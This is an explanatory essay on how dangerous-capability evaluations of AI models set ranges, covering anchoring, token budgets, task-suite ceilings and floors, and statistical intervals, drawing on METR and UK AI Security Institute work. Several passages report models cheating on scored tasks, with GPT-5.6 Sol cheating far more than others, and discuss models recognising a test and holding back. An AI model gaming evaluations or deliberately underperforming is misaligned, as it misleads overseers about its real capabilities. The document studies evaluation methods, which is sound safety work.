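# Anchoring and range-setting in dangerous-capability evaluation

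## What is a range in a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or can help a person do it. Common subjects include cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests before a model is released, partly because many developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability (a danger threshold).

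A dangerous-capability evaluation produces an estimate, and every such estimate has a range, which is the set of values that the test could return or that the evaluators treat as plausible. The range depends partly on arithmetic and partly on choices about tasks, computing budget (how much text or time a model may use before the evaluators stop it) and whom to believe. Human estimates are also subject to anchoring, a pull towards a number the person has just considered, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Evaluators usually know how the previous model scored, and anchoring on that score might make their ranges too narrow. Checking whether it does requires first specifying which range is meant.

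### One evaluation from threat to judgement

An evaluation starts from a threat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a constraint that stands between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, a model's explanation of uranium enrichment is far more useful to a state with a nuclear programme than to a novice, who would still lack centrifuges.

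Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe how to get from a threat to a test. They start with the decision that the test will inform, then work down to a concrete scenario, the capability that would make the critical difference in it, and the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. In their running example, the threat is a software developer with no security training who works at a piece of critical infrastructure. The critical capability is moving from machine to machine inside the network, and the dangerous level is code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. They design tasks only after this, some at that level of difficulty and some within a margin of it.

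METR, a research nonprofit that tests models from the large developers, followed these steps to evaluate OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Newer models have long overtaken it, but METR published the details of the evaluation. METR considered two threats: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run without humans. As a stand-in for both, it measured how well the model could do long software tasks without help.

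The tasks in an evaluation set the range of difficulty it can measure. METR used 170 tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person needs. Most estimates come from timing human contractors, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, some come from experts' judgment. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. Beyond the longest tasks, the curve still gives a number, but little data supports it. To see how long a horizon the suite could measure, METR imagined a composite agent that matches the best real agent on every task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, though METR warned that picking the luckiest agent each time biases this figure upwards.

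Results also vary with the test conditions, which creates another range. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. Under the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), elicitation should allow accurate measurement of the "full range" of capability that someone could likely attain. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, its highest budget to that date, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also swapped the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The time horizon was under an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's, although the two task sets were not quite identical. Readers can't see this range if only the best result is reported.

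Scoring rules are part of the conditions, and they can matter more than anything else. A monitoring model flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR (2026) found a much larger effect in June with a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating runs were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

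METR calculated a statistical interval, a range with a stated probability of containing the true value. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that width reflects the limited set of tasks, since the estimate would have been different if METR had drawn other tasks of the same sort. Adding tasks is therefore a legitimate way to narrow the interval. In January, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and got significantly tighter intervals for recent models (METR, 2026).

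*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on an Anthropic model by the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a chart with a band shaded from the worst run to the best. This band is not an interval in the sense above, because it has no stated probability and extra runs can widen it but never narrow it.

The last kind of range is the one that experts judge plausible. METR wanted an upper bound on what OpenAI might build over the following six months. It projected the growth in time horizons forward, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already held an equally capable model for 60 days, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR then wrote that most reasonable ways of doing this projection would stay below 20 hours, a wider range that its staff set by judgement rather than by formula, partly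 using confidential information from OpenAI. METR compared the 20-hour figure with its two threats when it concluded that the risk was low.

### Expected scores, anchors and coverage

An expected score is the result that evaluators plan for or predict before the test. METR had two, one from a trend line in which the time horizon doubles every seven months and one from a trend line in which it doubles every four, and its measurement fell between them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025, describes how staff draft their report before they get access to the model, including the headline statements they expect to make. They also ask the developer for its internal results, to use for calibration. Both habits are reasonable because testing windows are short and a plan fixed in advance leaves less room for error under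 pressure. They also give evaluators an expected score before the first run.

An expected score becomes an anchor if people then shift their estimate towards it. This is a psychological effect, and the existence of a plan does not show that it occurred.

Suppose two evaluators estimate what share of a class of hacking tasks a model could solve with good elicitation. One expects 35%, based on earlier models, and reports 30–40%. The other knows nothing about earlier models and reports 25–60%. Neither range is wrong merely because of its width, but the probability an evaluator attaches to such ranges can be wrong if it doesn't match how often they contain the true value. If one evaluator states 20 ranges as 90% intervals, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) is 55%, and the intervals are too narrow for the errors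 this evaluator makes. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because sound 90% intervals would do this badly less than once in 10,000 sets of 20, provided the cases are independent.

The first evaluator may well be right, because a good expectation is information and information ought to narrow a range. How good does it have to be? Say that the test runs alone support 25–60%, which is 17.5 points either side of the middle. If the runs and the expectation are independent and their errors follow bell curves, they combine like this:

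$$\frac{1}{w^2} = \frac{1}{w_{\text{runs}}^2} + \frac{1}{w_{\text{exp}}^2}$$

Each $w$ is half the width of a 90% interval. To get $w = 5$ when $w_{\text{runs}} = 17.5$, the evaluator needs a $w_{\text{exp}}$ of about 5.2. The combined range is then roughly 31–41%, close to the 30–40% in the example, and nearly all its precision comes from the expectation. So the first evaluator's narrow range is justified only if expectations of this kind have been within about five points of the true value nine times in ten.

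The errors in different models' scores are probably not independent. METR notes that the errors in its time horizons for different models are highly correlated because all the models face the same tasks. If those tasks are unrepresentative, an earlier model's score has the same flaw as the new model's, and combining the two narrows the range without making it more accurate.

METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol relied mostly on prior expectations. METR regarded none of its three figures as a robust measurement, and the interval around the middle one ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. It nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems defensible given several years of fairly regular progress, but a trend is least useful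 for judging a model that breaks it, which is the case a safety test most needs to catch.

### Shift, narrowing and cutting off

Three faults can leave the true value outside a range. Suppose the sound range is 25–60%, the anchor is 35%, and the true value turns out to be 55%.

| | Reported range | Middle | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound range | 25–60% | 42.5% | 35 points |
| Shift | 17.5–52.5% | 35% | 35 points |
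| Narrowing | 37.5–47.5% | 42.5% | 10 points |
| Cutting off at 50% | 25–50% | 37.5% | 25 points |

All three faulty ranges miss 55%, so the miss alone doesn't show a reader which fault caused it. A shift moves the middle of the range towards the anchor without changing the width. Narrowing reduces the width, and is an error only when coverage drops below the stated probability. The 30–40% range in the earlier example is both shifted and narrowed relative to 25–60%, so an experiment that records only people's best guesses would detect the shift but miss the narrowing.

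Cutting off happens when a test cannot return values outside certain limits, even if no one's beliefs are involved. If half of the tasks contain broken files, for instance, no model can score above 50%. METR found a mild version in its own suite. Seven of the tasks that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed were ambiguous or needed tools that the agent did not have, and removing those tasks raised the model's time horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. To fix this kind of fault, someone has to repair the tasks or write harder ones, since asking evaluators to be humbler would not help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), drawn up by government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking before testing whether a benchmark's range of difficulty suits the purpose.

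### Why underestimates matter most

Underestimating a dangerous capability and overestimating it do different kinds of harm. Gekker and colleagues note that a test which misses a critical capability can lead to decisions with serious risks, while one that is too strict needlessly restricts a useful model and erodes trust that evaluators will need later. A developer can lift such a restriction, but harm from a released model may be irreversible. Regulation also puts more weight on avoiding underestimates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code requires elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could manage. Overestimates also occur, for example when evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score. The AI Security Institute guards against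 this by keeping the two sets of tasks apart.

The evidence is also lopsided, because a genuine success shows that a model can do something, whereas a failure shows only that it did not do so in that attempt, under those conditions. The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 produced both. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take people an estimated 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself, which sets a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. The model never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the result was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment, as the institute noted.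 In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The extra training may explain the change, so the April result was not necessarily mistaken, but as an upper limit on the model line it would have been wrong within weeks.

Small numbers of attempts make this worse. In Gekker and colleagues' example, the dangerous level is a 10% success rate, and a model at that level will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time. A model may also recognise a test and hold back, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* includes in its definition of deception. METR looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found none, but acknowledged that it had no great way to rule it out. Gekker and colleagues leave open the question of how many sufficiently similar tasks a model must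 fail before one can conclude, with high probability, that it lacks the ability. Until someone answers it, the upper end of a range has to rest on something besides the failures, which in METR's two evaluations was largely the trend.

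## How do the tasks and the computing budget limit the scores that can appear?

If an evaluator stops every run at 2.5 million tokens and a model needs 10 million to finish a certain attack, the evaluator will record a failure each time, whatever they expected of the model. The tasks also limit the scores. A strong model that solves nearly all of them hits a ceiling, so its score doesn't measure how much more it could do. If nearly all models fail the tasks, the scores hit a floor and can't separate weak models from very weak ones.

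A low computing budget, a ceiling or a floor can cut off scores without anyone making an error of judgement, so none of these limits is evidence that an anchor influenced anyone. They still matter to anchoring, because a score that a limit has held down often becomes the expected score for the next model.

### What a larger budget reveals

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability an evaluation can miss when its computing budget is limited. The five researchers, all at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), but ran only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on all seven.

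The five main benchmarks were run on six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software engineering, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench grades medical advice against doctors' criteria. For cybersecurity, the team reused earlier AISI data from ten models on 71 hacking puzzles and five models on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

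Each model made five independent runs at every task. On the main benchmarks, it then made five more in which it was told after each answer whether it was correct. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and software summarized the earlier part of long runs so that the model could continue. The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the hacking puzzles and 100 million on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues describe the main budgets as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual ones. That is true of the lower end of common practice, but some published SWE-Bench Pro runs already use about 16 million tokens, and a cap of 30 million is less than double that.

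The team did not need separate runs for each budget. It noted how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, and then worked out what the average score would have been under any smaller cap $B$:

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \cdot \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le B)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $s_i$ is the final score of run $i$, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run had used when it reached that score. The last term is 1 if the run reached its final score within the cap and 0 if it didn't. A run that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a cap of 10 million and a success at 20 million. The calculation assumes that a model works the same way whatever its budget, but a model told that its budget was small might have tried to finish in fewer tokens.

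A curve reaches a plateau when more tokens stop raising the score. As a working rule, the team considered a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score rose at a rate below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points for the doubling.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Where the curves flatten |
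|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | Nowhere in the tested range, for any of six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Early for the two oldest models, while most later ones keep rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Always above the usual budget, and below 5 million for most models |
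| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Within the usual budget, for all six models |
| Hacking puzzles | not compared | 50 million | not compared | Nowhere in the tested range, for any of ten models |
| The Last Ones | not compared | 100 million | not compared | Two of five models flatten, three keep rising |

Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end, which makes TerminalBench look less sensitive to budget than it is. Its gain of 1.3 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research programme, starts lower and reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. For SWE-Bench Pro, the gain of 0.3 points is equivalent to roughly 1 point per tenfold increase. That is on the team's dividing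 line, which may be why the models fall on both sides of it.

The FrontierMath result is less certain because the subset had only 12 tasks, each worth about 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models (±11 points). Still, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving early, while the later models mostly kept improving, so a low cap would have hidden part of the difference between older and newer models. Across all the benchmarks, the newer models gained mainly by solving tasks that earlier models could not and by solving them more reliably. Using fewer tokens contributed less consistently.

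HealthBench is the clear case where a larger budget did not help. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where such feedback is weak or missing. This seems plausible, but the HealthBench plateau applies only to spending more tokens in one long run. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten runs and counted a success if any run succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. To benefit, a user would need to recognise the good answer among the ten, which a person without medical training might not be able to do.

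Runs could also end before reaching the token cap, because a separate model stopped a run once three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. When models got no feedback on their answers, this rule ended 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath and all of them on HealthBench. Some of the flattening on these three benchmarks may come from the rule or from models running out of new answers, and the data don't cleanly separate the two. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback reached the token cap.

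The high-budget scores are too high in one respect, because a run counted as solved if any of its answers was right. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks when the team scored only the first or the last answer. In another respect the scores are too low, because the team used a single simple scaffold and did not tune it to each benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what larger budgets can achieve. I expect that to hold best in cybersecurity, where an attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked.

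Readers of published scores often can't tell whether a cap on tokens or turns affected the results. The team examined 61 sources for the five main benchmarks, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no turn limit.

### Why a cap stops the longest tasks first

A cap doesn't affect all tasks equally. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, and looked up the smallest number of tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. This number rose with the time that a skilled person would need, roughly as a power law:

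$$c(t) \approx k\,t^{a}, \qquad t_{\max} = \left(\frac{B}{k}\right)^{1/a}$$

Here $c(t)$ is the number of tokens needed for a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ was between about 0.7 and 1.0. The second expression gives the longest task that fits into a budget $B$. If $a$ is 1, halving the budget halves that length. Shorter tasks still get a full attempt, but longer ones are scored as failures even if the model could have solved them with a larger budget. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

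The data scatter widely around this relationship, and AISI has tested it only in software and cybersecurity. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. This is a faster rise than the fitted exponents predict. With an exponent of at most 1, a task 60 times as long should need at most 60 times the tokens, but the rule implies about 1,000 times. It is therefore best read as a rough guide to orders of magnitude.

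Larger token budgets greatly increase measured cyber ability. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. AISI also calculated 80% time horizons, the length of task that a model completes four times in five. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14.

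A sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated, using the 2.5-million cap, that the frontier's horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, someone who relied on the low-budget figure would underestimate the frontier by about 13 months of progress.

The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's news report on the study, *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. The exact numbers deserve little weight because a one-year trend rests on few frontier models. The direction of the difference is more reliable, because newer models make better use of extra tokens and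 so their scores fall more under a cap.

A limit in one test can thus affect forecasts for the next. An evaluator who extends the low-budget trend will underestimate a new model's performance at a high budget, even if they extrapolate perfectly. The error needs no psychological explanation, because it arises from data that stop at too low a budget.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, offers an explanation for the small budgets. Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results. Models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens mostly added cost. Models from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones, so the old caps, which had been sensible, became outdated quite quickly. Evaluators may have anchored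 on earlier models, but cost and habit explain the small budgets just as well, and neither AISI study recorded what evaluators believed when they chose them.

A single run costs a modest amount, but the total adds up over many runs. AISI's runs at the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost around $3,600 per model, not counting repeats at other settings. Irregular's hardest tasks cost close to $100 per run.

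The returns also diminish. AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling. Each further 5 points takes twice as many additional tokens as the previous 5, but a change of this size could move a model across a danger threshold.

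Irregular proposes deciding when to stop spending by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. With a tiny budget, this cost per success is very high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The low point shows the budget at which a success costs least, not the most a model can do, and a well-funded attacker might pay more per success to reach a harder target. Evaluators who set their cap at the low point should do so because it suits the attacker they have in mind.

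Both AISI studies are limited by small samples, and the March study was too small to estimate exact success rates. METR saw modest gains from giving GPT-5.1-Codex-Max larger budgets, which suggests that the pattern may be weaker outside hacking. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so average scores can rise even as scores on quite a few tasks fall.

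### When a model outgrows the tasks

More tokens can't help once a model has solved most of the tasks. METR's time horizon shows what happens then. In a note from March 2026, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

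To locate $h$, the fit needs tasks on both sides of it, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes as easier tasks that a model can solve and harder tasks that it can't. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, leading models such as o3 had horizons of around 110 minutes, and the suite contained many longer tasks. By early 2026, few tasks were still longer than the leading models' horizons. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite, METR counted 31 that take people eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only 5 of those. Only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

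METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would still have a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task, the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The suite therefore had no tasks long enough for the fitted curve to predict near-certain failure. Beyond 30 hours, the curve is extrapolated from a formula fitted to easier tasks.

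METR demonstrated the consequence by changing the model's record so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was strictly better than the real one. Under the formula, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter length. With plenty of long tasks, failures on them would have held the curve in place.

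A few tasks at the top of the suite can also change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

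Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reached a similar conclusion outside the official notes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the interval around the same model's horizon was very wide, 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks, and that the suite could barely distinguish between levels of ability in this range.

Changing the task suite also changes the scores of models well below its ceiling. When METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The choice of tasks, like the computing budget, therefore affects both the scores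 and the trend that evaluators use to predict the next one.

Even within the suite's range, difficulty for an AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's 228 tasks for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady doublings of the horizon may hide uneven progress, which is another reason for caution when using a trend to set the expected score.

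Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what the suite could measure. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of the model to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite's tasks. It reported the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

With that wording, METR declined to give an exact figure in a range where its tasks can't be used to distinguish one strong model from another. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so METR was not claiming near-certainty that the true horizon is above 16. The upper end of 55 hours is longer than any task in the suite, so no observed success or failure at that length supports it. Models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours could get the same label.

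METR's progress report for February 2026 already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated and called for longer tasks (METR, 2026), so the ceiling can't be attributed to evaluators expecting too little of the model. Writing a good task of 20 hours or more takes time, as does having skilled people attempt it for pay.

In early September, Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's main chart, although METR had published its disputed figures for GPT-5.6 Sol separately in June. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new METR measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also wrote in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology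 Review report, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The 16-hour limit comes from the original suite, so it does not necessarily apply to the new one.

### When almost everyone fails

On the harder tasks, by contrast, every model may fail. In one of the new tests, METR asked models to design AI evaluations and had its own staff judge the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. That result is informative about the models as a group, but if every model scores zero, the test can't show which is closest to succeeding or whether the next model is better.

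A model's score can also stop rising with more tokens while it is still near the bottom of the scale. On The Last Ones, the two models whose curves flattened before 100 million tokens were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues think they flattened for opposite reasons: the older model got stuck near the bottom, while the newer one levelled off at a high average, though short of completing every step. They could distinguish the two cases, which look the same if you only know that the curve is flat, because AISI gives credit for partial progress through the 32 steps.

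Floor effects also occur in studies of people. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI help completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. That is 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76.

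The trial's size limited the effects it could detect. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, groups this large have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share who finished from 6.6% to about 22%, so AI help would have had to more than triple that share. A smaller benefit would probably have gone unnoticed.

A standard 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI help to about 7 points better. This rules out a very large benefit for novices of this kind using those models under those conditions. But AI help could still have doubled the success rate, because a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% is 6.6 points, just inside the interval. With two more successes, the AI group would have done better than the group without AI.

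The low success rate makes this worse, because 144 of the 153 participants got the same result on the main outcome and the comparison depends on the nine who finished. If a model helped someone who would have failed at the first task to reach the last one without completing it, the main outcome would not change. Scoring each task separately can reveal such progress, but evaluators then have to judge how much partial success matters to the threat in question.

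A trial with few successes would be just as imprecise if its planners had no view about the outcome, so none of this suggests that this trial's planners had anchored on a low or a high expectation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many novices as took part.

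## What does the interval around a score cover?

The interval in the novice trial accounted only for the possibility that a different set of novices would have done better or worse. The interval around a model's score usually accounts for chance variation between runs and for the choice of tasks, but not for anything the evaluators held fixed, such as the prompt, tools, computing budget or scoring rule.

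### Runs, tasks and the standard error

Suppose evaluators give a model 20 hacking tasks and five attempts at each. Results vary between attempts at the same task, because a language model picks its words partly at random. They also vary between tasks, because some are harder for the model than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger stock of similar tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the average score, is then

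$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $K$ is the number of runs per task. $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance (average squared deviation) of the model's true success rate across tasks, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

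In Miller's worked example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks, which makes $V_{\text{tasks}}$ 1/12 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ 1/6. With 20 tasks and one run each, the interval is ±22 points. Five runs per task reduce it to ±15, but even unlimited runs only reduce it to ±13, because the uncertainty from the choice of tasks remains. An evaluator who runs each task five times and treats the 100 attempts as independent will report ±10, which is narrower than the interval from unlimited runs.

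The interval should account for the choice of tasks only if the claim extends beyond the tasks in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all tasks of that kind. For benchmark accuracy, $V_{\text{tasks}}$ drops out of the formula, and the interval in the example shrinks from ±15 points to ±8. Safety evaluators nearly always need generalized accuracy, because attackers will attempt tasks other than the 20 in the test. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance.

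Comparing the two variances also helps an evaluator decide whether to add questions or repeat the existing ones. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others, so adding questions would help most. On "Formal Fallacies", their answers to the same question varied more between runs, which makes repeats more useful.

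### Why related tasks belong together

If five of the 20 hacking tasks use the same vulnerable web server, a model that understands the server may solve all five, and one that doesn't may fail all five. Treating them as five independent results makes the interval too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey statistics for the size of this effect:

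$$D = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Here $m$ is the average number of tasks in a family, $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, and $D$ is the factor by which the variance grows. With five families of four tasks and a correlation of 0.5, $D$ is 2.5. The 20 tasks contain as much information as eight independent ones, and the correct interval is about 1.6 times as wide as one that treats all 20 as independent. Miller found a larger effect with real models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, grouping increased the standard error by only about 10%.

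Miller's method estimates the correlation from the results, which works poorly with few families. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and below that the corrected standard errors still tend to be too small. METR's suite of software tasks has around 80 families. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly draws families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It refits its curve to each sample and takes the interval from the spread of the results. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 tasks counts like about 4.5 separate ones.

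The kind of tasks in a suite can affect the width of the interval more than the number of tasks. METR reported that after it enlarged its task suite by a third in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Adding a third more tasks of average usefulness would have lowered it much less, so the added long tasks probably explain the improvement.

Evaluators don't always know which tasks are related. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray automatically group test prompts with similar meanings and correct for the groups. This reduced the average error by 4–73% on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, so the benefit depends heavily on the test.

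### What a hierarchical Bayesian model does

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each possible success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical version that the UK's AI Security Institute built for evaluations. It gives each family of tasks its own success rate, assumes that these rates come from one shared distribution, and estimates that distribution's average and spread from all the results.

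The estimate for each family therefore moves towards the overall average, and it moves furthest where there are few results. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose the families average 40%, and the variation among them gives this average the weight of ten attempts. A family with no successes in 4 attempts then gets an estimate of 29%, while one with no successes in 40 gets 8%. Partial pooling resembles anchoring, except that the results determine how strong the pull is, and it is weak if the families differ widely.

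Partial pooling works well when the families are comparable, but it is risky when only one of them tests the skill that matters. In the same example, a model that succeeds in all 4 attempts at writing an exploit would get an estimated success rate of 57%, because it did worse at everything else. The interval around that estimate would be wide, but an evaluator who reported only the overall average would hide this warning sign.

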